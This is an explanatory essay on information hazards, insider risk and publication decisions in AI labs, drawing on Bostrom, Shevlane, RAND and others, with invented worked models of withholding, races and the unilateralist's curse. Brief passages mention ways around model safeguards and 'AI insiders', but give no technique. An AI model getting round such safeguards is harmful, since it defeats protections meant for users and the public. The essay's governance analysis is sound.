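# Who decides whether a research result is too dangerous to share: information hazards and insider risk in AI labs

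## What makes a research result dangerous to share, and what does insider risk have to do with it?

AI laboratories, the companies and institutes that build large AI models, also produce research results. A team might find a cheaper way to train a model, learn what a model can do by testing it, or discover that a safety feature fails. Scientists normally publish such findings, and AI researchers have often released their code too. But a few results could do harm if they spread, by helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or by giving a powerful technique to people who will use it carelessly. Someone then has to decide who may learn of these results.

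The debate over such cases uses the philosophical term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. It also uses *insider risk*, a term from security work, for the risk that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or misuses what they can reach, whether deliberately, under pressure or by mistake.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or "potential dissemination", of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He set aside false information, though it can also hurt people. The word "potential" means that an unshared result on a lab's server already counts. The definition sets no minimum level of harm and leaves out the benefits of sharing, which may be far larger. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the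 best response to a hazard is to ignore it. The term has since become common enough among people who worry about existential risk that Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* set out to correct misconceptions about it.

Bostrom's catalogue lists more than thirty kinds of information hazard, including minor ones such as hearing a football score before watching the match. Three of them are most relevant to a research lab.

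A *data hazard* is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* can arise even when everything is already in print. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and drawing attention to a potent one shortens the search.

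Data hazards are unusually serious in AI research because researchers who publish code and a trained model are releasing a working tool, whereas a physics paper on fission only describes how something works. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, says such software has a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because scientists treat it as knowledge even though it is also a tool.

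### Five kinds of lab result

The first example is a cheaper training method. Training, the long computation that turns data into a working model, is very expensive at the frontier. If a lab found a method that halved the cost, a competent rival team might need only a sentence or two of description to copy it, which makes the method mainly an idea hazard. The harm is indirect, since all developers speed up, including those who take fewer precautions. Bostrom described a similar trap in weapons research, where a leading country whose discoveries leak may gain no lasting lead, and both sides end up with more destructive weapons.

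Such a method is also hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American policy research institute RAND, lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain this kind of knowledge. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, as RAND points out. They can leak through a conversation or a screen that somebody else can see.

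A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with something like making a biological weapon. The test transcripts may contain the instructions the testers feared, which would be a data hazard. The headline finding contains no instructions, but a would-be attacker could learn from it which model to try and what to try it for, which makes it an attention hazard. The more defenders focus on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. But governments and other labs would also need the headline finding to take precautions, so the case for withholding the transcripts is much stronger than the case for withholding the finding.

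When a model discovers a software vulnerability, a flaw that could let an intruder in, the details are a data hazard, but most of the danger passes once the software's maker has issued a fix and users have installed it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites computer security as a field where delay allows time to build defences. The news that the model can find such flaws stays hazardous for longer, because fixing one program doesn't remove the flaws in others.

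A way around a safeguard gets a model to do something its training and filters should make it refuse. The exact wording that works is data, while the general trick behind it is an idea that may also work on other companies' models. A lab that finds a fix can apply it to its own service, but not to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Knowing that an approach works can help others reproduce it, even if they don't know the method. Bostrom's example is again the nuclear bomb, whose demonstration made others more likely to try to build one and succeed. An AI research team that knows an approach works can focus on it instead of spreading its effort over ten candidates, and can persist through early failures. This knowledge is probably the hardest of the five to contain. A product may reveal it, and so may a conspicuous silence, because an adversary who notices concealment can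 infer that there is something worth concealing. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### Hazard, trade secret, embarrassment

Bostrom's definition covers harm to anyone, so his catalogue includes an *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that another firm obtains a company's know-how, and an *embarrassment hazard*, the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out. This breadth is harmless in a philosopher's typology, but in a lab that has to decide what to withhold, it puts the company's losses and the public's losses under one name. It is more useful here to limit information hazards to those that threaten people outside the company, the sense behind Whittlestone and Ovadya's concern with malicious use. By contrast, a trade secret is valuable to a company because its rivals lack it,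 and an embarrassing finding makes the company look bad.

A result can be dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing without being the other two. Bostrom notes that the genomes of the Ebola and smallpox viruses are in the public domain. They are dangerous in the wrong hands, but they are not trade secrets and embarrass no one. A study of what customers will pay for a chatbot subscription is valuable to a competitor but poses no danger to the public. A test in which a company's model loses to a rival's is only embarrassing, and anyone with access to both models can repeat it.

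In April 2025 the Financial Times reported something close to that last example at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays the report's main claim, that seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting of papers and said it was meant to protect the company's edge. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the researchers said that the lab had held back work in which Google's own models did worse. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems to avoid seeming "hostile".

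These accounts all rest on one newspaper's interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence. A flaw in another lab's model can be a real hazard until its owner fixes it, so a careful lab might well delay a paper describing it. But the researchers described the motive for holding back the papers on vulnerabilities as courtesy between competitors, which is unrelated to the hazard.

Labs have good reason to call a result too dangerous to publish when they are really withholding it because it is valuable or awkward. Danger sounds like a better reason, and outsiders can hardly check the claim without seeing the result. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes for publication decisions partly so that labs could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A claim of danger can also work as advertising, as one critic suspected when OpenAI held back its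 GPT-2 language model in 2019. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

The opposite confusion gets less attention. A lab that treats a hazardous result as an ordinary trade secret will guard it from competitors, but may never ask whether a software maker or a government should be told. The cheaper training method is the hardest case for an outsider to judge, because it is both a trade secret and a hazard, and the lab would act in much the same way whichever it cared about.

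### Why the people who know are part of the risk

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, distinguishes insider *threat* from insider *risk*. An insider threat is a person or group that intends to cause harm or is likely to. Insider risk is the likelihood and impact of harm from anything an insider does or fails to do, so it applies to everyone with access, including people who are loyal.

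Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion, and CISA mentions some who stole intellectual property in the false hope of advancing their careers. Some careless insiders know the security rules and ignore them, while others make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and emailing a sensitive document to a competitor. CISA's page has no separate heading for coerced insiders, and its nearest entry covers insiders whom outside criminals recruit. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that CISA revised its longer guide on 9 September 2026. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, the head of a security company welcomed the agency's move beyond the stereotype of the disgruntled thief, since an insider may equally be "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware that they are helping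 an attacker."

Coercion has a counterpart in Bostrom's list, the *knowing-too-much hazard*, in which possessing information can make a person a target. A lab that tells an employee about a hazardous result therefore puts the employee at risk as well as the secret. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, extends the idea of an insider to AI tools that take over people's tasks, and describes the risks from these "AI insiders" as even more opaque than those from human ones.

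Each additional person a lab tells about a hazardous result could leak it, but could also notice that the result is more dangerous than its discoverers think or that the planned precaution will fail. As a toy model of this trade-off, suppose that everyone who knows has a 1% chance of leaking and a 20% chance of spotting a danger the discoverers missed, all independently. Among *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one person spots the danger is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

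| People told | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone spots the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | about 10% | about 89% |
| 100 | about 63% | nearly 100% |

On these numbers, the first ten people provide most of the scrutiny, and the next ninety mostly add to the risk of leaks. The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is too optimistic, because ten colleagues from one team will tend to miss the same thing. Who a lab tells may well matter more than how many people it tells. RAND's central principle for protecting insights is *compartmentalisation*, which means limiting knowledge of a project to named people who need it for their work. That advice addresses leaks but leaves each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection.

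Researchers can also take knowledge to a rival lab without breaking any rule. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) gives figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers work. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions for research-minded staff. If they are right, withholding papers helps drive away the people who know what is in them. However, the evidence is mostly about timing, and better pay elsewhere could also explain the departures.

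### The four decisions inside "sharing"

Sharing a research result involves at least four decisions: whether to write it down, whom to tell inside the lab, whom to tell outside in confidence, and whether to publish. An earlier decision, whether to look for the result at all, can make the others unnecessary. Bostrom suggests investing less in discovering certain kinds of information. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk before a project starts, though they concede this is difficult when research aims at very general capabilities.

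Once a result is written down, a thief can copy it or a careless colleague can forward it. But nobody can properly check an unwritten result, and it may be lost when its discoverer changes jobs. For the most detailed data hazards, a lab can compromise by recording that a test succeeded and leaving out the steps.

Telling more people inside the lab allows more scrutiny of the result but raises the risk of a leak. Telling outsiders in confidence makes sense when they can do something the lab cannot. For example, a software maker can repair a flaw, and a government agency can judge whether a weapons recipe would work. But these outsiders then become insiders whom the lab neither hired nor supervises.

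Whittlestone and Ovadya divide publication decisions into content (what a lab releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A lab can describe a finding without the method, or wait some months to publish. It can also skip the press release, which for an attention hazard may matter more than anything in the paper. But it cannot take a publication back. Shevlane explains that under the ordinary rules of AI conferences, nobody owns the knowledge in a published paper, and its authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the idea.

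Shevlane uses the scholar Stephen Hilgartner's term *knowledge-control regime* for rules of this sort, which allocate entitlements and burdens over knowledge. Military classification and a therapist's duty of confidentiality are both examples. Such a regime can give one scientist a right to see another's data, which obliges the other to supply it, or it can merely leave someone free to pass a secret to a trusted friend. A lab needs rules like these for each of the four decisions, and different people can have authority over different decisions. The early ones are the easiest to make by accident. An engineer who pastes a surprising result into a company-wide chat has already written it down and told everyone inside, probably without noticing that there was a decision to make.

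## How can one judge whether a result is too dangerous to share?

An engineer who stops before pasting a result into the company chat needs a way to judge how dangerous it is. Scholars have proposed several, ranging from a few lines of advice to a 26-question form. They largely agree that an assessor should find out who could use the result, how much it adds to what those people already have, how soon somebody else would find it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and whether the lab could reverse its decision later.

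A list of factors isn't enough to determine whether a result is too dangerous to share. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said it considered "risk and scale of benefit vs downside, nature and uniqueness, and mitigation options" before sharing research. Google didn't say how much weight to give each factor, so two careful reviewers could apply them to the same paper and disagree.

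Whittlestone and Ovadya trace many such disagreements to different beliefs about the world. Some researchers worry most about misuse, while others worry that secrecy will let a few rich companies and countries control AI. Some doubt that holding a result back achieves anything. People also expect different things of future systems, and someone who expects far more dangerous ones soon has a reason to review today's fairly harmless results carefully, as practice.

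### Who could use it, and what would it add?

According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, misuse is likely only if malicious actors notice a capability, have the skills and resources to deploy it, and gain enough from it to keep going. Whether these conditions hold depends on which actors the assessor has in mind. A method that halves the cost of training is useless to someone without a data centre but very valuable to a rival lab. Using the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards takes almost no skill.

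A case from biology shows how hard it is to judge an attacker's abilities. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but never carried out its planned attack. Since reading the open literature wasn't enough, an assessor would want to know what stopped the group. A paper that supplied the missing step would be much more dangerous than one that repeated a step the group had already managed.

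The most developed account of when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). One of its starting points is that publication makes a difference only to people who would not otherwise have had the knowledge. A first-rate intelligence service may already have the result, and an amateur may be unable to use it. The attackers who matter most are those in between, who can use the result but are unlikely to discover it themselves. When AI researchers release code and a trained model along with the paper, they widen this group, because using the result then takes less skill.

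The same test applies to defenders. If the people who would have to respond to a danger already know about it, publishing a paper on it does little to help them, even if they favor openness.

### Does publication favour attack or defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the same paper can help both attackers and defenders. For each side, they consider whether it would have had the knowledge anyway and how well it can absorb and apply it. For defence, they also consider how many more people would work on a solution once they knew of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. Publication tends to favour defence when attackers already know the secret and defenders can fix the problem quickly and completely, and to favour attack when the paper teaches attackers something new and defenders can do little about it.

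Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker may well find the flaw independently, so keeping it secret can leave users exposed without their knowing it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can usually write a patch and send it to users over the internet. Security researchers therefore have good reasons to favour disclosure, though they have argued for decades about its timing.

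AI researchers borrowed much of their thinking about publication from that argument, and Shevlane and Dafoe think this was a mistake. Many misuses of AI depend on how people and institutions behave, which is slower and more expensive to change than a faulty line of code. Suppose a lab discovers how to copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but no update can stop a grandfather from trusting a caller who sounds like his grandson. Software that detects fake voices would help a little, until forgers adapted to it.

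Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies by field, so an assessor has to work it out for each kind of result and cannot take the answer from computer security. This does not mean that publishing AI research generally favours attackers. Their framework also allows for AI results that do resemble software flaws, such as a bug that a model finds in a web browser. The framework is conceptual, and they do not measure how much misuse any publication has caused or prevented.

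### A worked example in invented units

A simple calculation, with invented numbers and units, shows how to combine the answers. Suppose a result, once public, brings *b* units of benefit a month, and *h* units of added harm a month until a defence is ready. The defence takes *D* months to build. Other people will rediscover the result and publish it in *T* months. The lab can publish now or wait until the defence is ready.

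Waiting changes what happens only until the defence arrives or the others publish, whichever comes first. That period is min(*D*, *T*) months long, where "min" means the smaller of the two. In each of those months the world avoids *h* units of harm and misses *b* units of benefit, so the gain from withholding is

(*h* − *b*) × min(*D*, *T*).

Suppose publishing brings a monthly benefit *b* of 2 units and a monthly harm *h* of 5, and a defence will be ready in *D* = 6 months. Each month of withholding then gains 3 units. If others will publish in four months, withholding gains 3 × 4 = 12 units. If they will publish in half a month, it gains only 1.5. The gain never exceeds 18, however slow the others are, because the defence is ready after six months and the lab then has no reason to wait. If the monthly benefit is larger than the monthly harm, the gain is negative and the lab should publish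 at once.

An assessor who wants to publish can always justify it by assuming a small *T*. Shevlane and Dafoe limit this by counting the chance that attackers outside the scientific community will find the result independently, but rejecting the argument that another scientist would publish it anyway. If every lab expects its rivals to publish within two weeks, they will all rush to publish, and their expectations will come true only because everyone held them. The argument is therefore circular when a whole field is choosing a rule for its members. A single lab deciding about a single paper is in a weaker position because it has to take its rivals' habits as given.

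Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, suggest a way for a lab to act without guessing *T*. The researchers write up their finding, give it a verifiable timestamp and keep it in an encrypted repository until another team publishes something similar. If nobody does so within a set time, they may publish it. The physicist Robert Hooke used a similar method in the seventeenth century, publishing his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the two teams would probably have to share the citations, that someone would have to judge whether the second finding was similar enough, and that research useful for safety might come out later than it should.

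### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is that defenders can't start work on a problem until they hear of it. It assumes that they finish in *D* months whether or not the lab publishes. Suppose that only outsiders can build the defence, that they need six months from the day they learn of the result, and that others will rediscover and publish it in month four. The other numbers stay the same.

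| What the lab does | Months of harm | Harm | Benefit missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tells only the defenders | 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Tells nobody | 6 | 30 | 8 | 38 |

If the lab tells only the defenders, they finish in month six, two months after the rediscovery. This saves 12 units compared with publishing at once, the same gain as before. If the lab tells nobody, the defenders start in month four and finish in month ten. The public then suffers as much harm as immediate publication would have caused, only later, and also goes without the benefit for four months, so total secrecy is 8 units worse than publishing at once.

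Biologists have used the middle option. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who found a new and highly lethal nerve toxin, left its genetic sequence out of their first paper, and gave it to colleagues so that they could develop an antitoxin quickly. Computer security has a system for this, called coordinated disclosure. This approach works best when the lab can name the people who will build the defence. In the voice-copying example, the defence includes millions of people learning to distrust a familiar voice, and a lab can't tell them all in confidence.

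The formula also leaves out the fact that a lab can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish. Wasil and colleagues think this should count when a lab is deeply uncertain. How much it should count depends on what the lab could learn by waiting. Suppose the benefit is still 2 units a month, but the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 3 units a month, and one month of tests would show which. The defence still takes six months, and rivals are years behind. The average harm, 1.5, is lower than the benefit, so the formula favours publishing now. But compared with publishing now, a lab that waits for the tests loses 2 units if the result proves harmless, and gains 6 if it proves harmful and the lab withholds it for the full six months. Waiting therefore gains the lab 2 units on average, but only if it runs the tests.

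Assuming a steady amount of harm each month is reasonable for fraud but not for catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of losing 5,000 units has the same average as a certain loss of 5, yet most people would treat the two very differently. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers should concentrate on rare extreme outcomes because an average can look excellent while hiding them. The single quantity *b* also obscures the concentration of power, which is much of the harm from secrecy that Whittlestone and Ovadya discuss. A lab that gains power by withholding results is badly placed to judge how many units everyone else loses as a result.

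### Three written tools

A formula will not help a researcher who has never thought about misuse, and several authors have written questionnaires and templates that prompt people to think about it. The three described here are scholars' proposals, although the Meselson Center designed its framework for its own research and is the only group that reports trying its tool on real projects. None of the three papers offers evidence that its tool leads to better decisions.

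Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers answer ten questions before any major publication and that the lab's leaders, perhaps with a review board, read the answers. In one question, the researchers imagine that their release has caused a catastrophe, defined as an incident with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain what might have happened. If they can give even a somewhat plausible explanation, they should consider another form of release. In another, they consider whether the same work, if released by a different group, would help their own lab build powerful AI or push it to hurry. If so, publishing the work would probably do the same to their rivals. This question helps identify the danger of a cheaper training method, which an assessor who considered only terrorists and thieves would miss.

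The remaining questions cover hype, the benefits of disclosure, the effect on less cautious labs, and what would happen if every lab released work of this kind. Researchers also say whether they have consulted outsiders and whether colleagues have tried to find faults in the publication plan. They finish by proposing what to release, to whom, when, how and why, and how they would prevent leaks and monitor the effects.

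The case for the questionnaire rests on evidence from other fields. Wasil and colleagues cite reviews that link checklists in health care to better detection of risks and fewer fatal complications. But a surgical checklist consists largely of steps that someone either has or hasn't carried out, whereas imagining how a paper might contribute to a disaster is guesswork. The questionnaire's designers report no trial of it, and they warn that researchers may fill it in as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made, in which case it could give a false sense of safety. They advise starting before a team has written its paper, which may help a little because people find it easier to change a plan than to withhold finished work.

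The Meselson Center's framework adds scores and a timetable. A project leader completes a form of ten questions while the proposal is still in draft, which usually takes less than half an hour. A leader who expects no information hazard can say so in the first question and skip the questions about risk. For other projects, the form covers both risks and benefits, including whether the information could help counter the harm it might cause. After approval, the team completes a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

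In Atanda and colleagues' method, the research team rates several kinds of likelihood from 1 to 5 and combines the ratings into one score. A second score, for consequences, depends partly on whether anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse. The two scores together place the project in one of four risk groups on a five-by-five grid. Low risk requires no action. At intermediate risk, the researchers publish without hazardous details such as the method or sensitive data. At high risk, they continue the project but share its results only with selected people who need them. At critical risk, they don't do the research. In the paper's example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is intermediate risk.

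Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid gives the same likelihood score to a danger with a 0.01% chance and one with a 1% chance, although the second is a hundred times as likely. This hardly matters for minor harms but could change the decision for a pandemic. They recommend special care with unlikely but grave events, including a direct estimate of the expected harm. Anyone adapting the framework for an AI lab should take that advice seriously, because the worst AI results may well pose such dangers.

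The developers tried their questions on invented scenarios in a tabletop exercise, then did dry runs with existing and ongoing RAND projects. These tests can reveal confusing questions, but they can't show whether the final scores are right. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, gives no results from the dry runs. The framework is also narrower than an AI lab would need. They built it for biosecurity research, including AI in biology, and offer it to others as a starting point.

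Navaie's code of practice for AI safety research makes openness the default and puts the burden of proof on those who want to withhold a result. A committee that wants to restrict one has to complete a five-part template. It must describe who could misuse the material, how and on what scale; estimate how plausible and how large the harm is; consider whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it; choose a level of disclosure; and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A missing part is grounds for refusing the restriction. The review requirement is a useful addition to the other tools because a dangerous result may become common knowledge within months.

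Disclosure can be ranked in four levels. The examples in the last column are invented and concern a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

| Level | What the researchers release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, test methods and overall results | The whole test, after the model showed no dangerous skill |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason | The finding and a general account of the method, but no transcripts |
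| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The transcripts, to a government testing body |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material when the risk has fallen | A notice today, and the details once safeguards are in place |

The ladder is meant to let people check a claim without receiving everything they would need to repeat the dangerous part. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish their trial plans and the side effects they find but keep their manufacturing methods private. L2, the second rung from the bottom of the table, is especially useful when a lab's claim of danger might be an excuse, because an independent expert can look at the evidence.

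The ladder has two weaknesses. The first is that Navaie uses it to protect commercial secrets as well as to contain hazards, so readers can't tell from a paper's level which purpose the lab had in mind. The template helps, since a lab guarding a trade secret should find it hard to describe a credible attacker. The second weakness concerns attention hazards. Navaie wants a public log of every restriction and believes that disclosing a restriction's existence and basic rationale will not defeat its purpose. That is plausible for a set of transcripts, but when the dangerous part of a result is that something works, even a brief notice may give it away.

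Navaie reports no test of the template or the ladder. He did test a rubric for scoring how well published papers meet the code's eight principles. He applied it to eight influential papers, and a second person independently scored three of them. The two agreed on 83% of 24 judgements, which suggests that other people can use the rubric, but the test did not cover decisions to withhold results. Navaie calls the code a well-specified proposal and "not a validated intervention".

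### When the danger is a race between labs

To judge how a paper will affect competition between labs, an assessor needs some theory of how competitors respond to news. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers one in a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. On this account, a lab that publishes an impressive test score may do harm even if the score is of no use to a criminal.

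Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revised that conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a journal article about states racing for a dangerous military technology. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, summarises the same model as applied to AI in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In the model, the technology may cause a disaster that hurts everyone, including the loser of the race, and each competitor has to trade safety against performance. The competitors reason correctly from whatever they know and expect their rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare what happens when nobody knows how capable anyone is, when each competitor knows only its own capability, and when everyone's capability is public.

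They also vary how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In a standard formula from the economics of contests, a competitor with performance *x* beats one with performance *y* with probability *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ), where a higher *r* means a more decisive race. A competitor that is 10% ahead wins about 52% of the time when *r* = 1 and about 99% of the time when *r* = 50.

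Public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects on a race. If competitors discover that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little to gain from rushing. If they discover that they are close, they may cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, because a slightly lower safety standard can turn defeat into victory. As the race becomes less decisive, the first effect becomes stronger, and public knowledge leaves the competitors better off overall. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that public information is more dangerous than private information therefore holds only when decisiveness is high. According to GovAI's summary, more decisive races are also at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions the researchers examined.

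The danger also increases when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. The researchers attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the harm. This suggests that an assessor should consider trailing labs as well as the leader, since a careless lab can cause a disaster even if it doesn't win.

The model weakens the case for a general rule of secrecy about capabilities, but it gives a particular lab only limited guidance. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. A market where several companies can sell similar products looks much less decisive than a contest where the first to build some system gains lasting military dominance, and people in the field disagree about which of these they are in. The model also compares making everyone's capabilities public with keeping them all private, whereas a lab usually decides about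 a single disclosure of its own.

Moreover, the knowledge in question is about how capable each competitor is, not how it became so. A paper that explains a cheaper training method reveals its authors' position, but it also helps competitors who are behind catch up, and may turn a race with a comfortable leader into a close one. A lab could accept the model's argument for publishing its test scores and still have a good reason to keep the method secret.

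Secrecy has another drawback that neither model includes. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, points out that if teams believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for them to trust one another. They would need that trust to agree to slow down.

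## Who should have the authority to decide?

Two careful people can answer the same questionnaire about the same paper and reach opposite conclusions. The outcome then depends on who holds the *decision right*, the recognised authority to decide whether, when and with whom the lab shares a result. If a lab has no rule about who decides, everyone who knows the result holds that right in practice, since any of them can post it online or describe it to someone at a conference.

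Under that arrangement, too much gets released, even when everyone involved cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives an invented case in which HIV-vaccine researchers accidentally create an airborne strain. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known. In the paper's real case, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them but hadn't,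 and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### How five careful people release a harmful result

Suppose that publishing a result has a true value of −1, meaning that it would leave the world worse off. Each researcher sees only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher publishes if their estimate is positive.

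A researcher therefore goes wrong only when the error is larger than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *n* researchers can each publish alone, the result stays secret only if all of them judge it correctly. The chance that it gets out is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is 0.159, one researcher's chance of going wrong. With five researchers the chance is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The members of the larger group are no more reckless than anyone else, but there are more of them, so it is more likely that somebody is unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

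A majority vote works far better. The harmful result gets out only 3% of the time, because at least three of the five have to make the same mistake.

### Vetoes have the opposite fault

Now suppose the true value is +1 and all five must agree before anyone publishes. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the result harmful, and one refusal blocks publication, so the useful result stays secret 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses.

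A lab that gives each of five departments a veto therefore makes mistakes as often as a lab with no rules, but of a different kind. Rules in between require two, three or four votes out of five.

| Votes needed to publish | Harmful result (−1) gets out | Useful result (+1) stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

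The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful result than to lose a useful one. Suppose harmful and useful results are equally common. Requiring four votes to release a result, instead of three, then makes sense only if releasing a harmful result is more than about five times as bad as losing a useful one. Requiring five votes instead of four makes sense only if it is about 150 times as bad. Releasing a recipe for a weapon might well be that bad, but releasing an ordinary paper on training methods probably would not be.

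A time limit makes a veto much less harmful to useful research. Suppose any of the five can pause publication for two weeks, after which the majority decides. A useful result would then be delayed 58% of the time but kept secret only 3% of the time. The harmful result would still be published only 3% of the time.

### Colleagues who think alike

These figures assume that the five make independent errors, which is unlikely if they work together and have read the same test report. Suppose that half of the variance in each person's error is common to all five. If each can publish alone, the harmful result gets out about 41% of the time instead of 58%. Under majority vote, it gets out about 11% of the time instead of 3%. If they always agree, both figures become 16%, the same as for one person deciding alone. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the case for a committee.

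An interest does more damage when all five people share it. Suppose all five would gain from publishing, and each therefore overrates the result by 1. Each is then wrong about the harmful result half the time, and so is the majority, because voting cancels random errors but not a shared bias. The bias can also favor secrecy, because employees who own shares in the company may overrate the danger of telling competitors something valuable.

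Adding a few outsiders to a biased committee helps, but it doesn't fix the problem. If one of the five members is an outsider without the bias, the majority still releases the harmful result about 37% of the time. With two outsiders, the figure is about 24%. These estimates may be too high, since an outsider with a good argument can change other members' votes. Still, a lab that appoints one external member has solved only a small part of the problem, even if it calls the committee independent.

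### Lifting the curse without a vote

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that people who disagree should share their evidence and reasoning. They recognise that this can defeat the purpose when the disagreement is about an information hazard, because spreading the information may be the act in dispute. For example, a researcher who asks twenty colleagues whether a secret is safe to tell reveals it to all of them.

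Researchers can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate because, if she wins, she probably guessed too high. Similarly, a researcher can ask what it would mean if nobody else who knew the result wanted to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for publishing when the true values of results follow a bell curve around zero. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate of the result's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. When four people use that threshold, a harmful result worth −1 is published about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a useful one worth +1 is still published 94% of the time.

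This method requires no communication, so it creates no new leaks. However, each researcher has to know roughly how many others hold the result and how reliable they are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, objects that informal discussions treat the curse as afflicting all agents, whatever they are like. The calculation supports that objection, since the curse affects people much less when they know about it and adjust for it.

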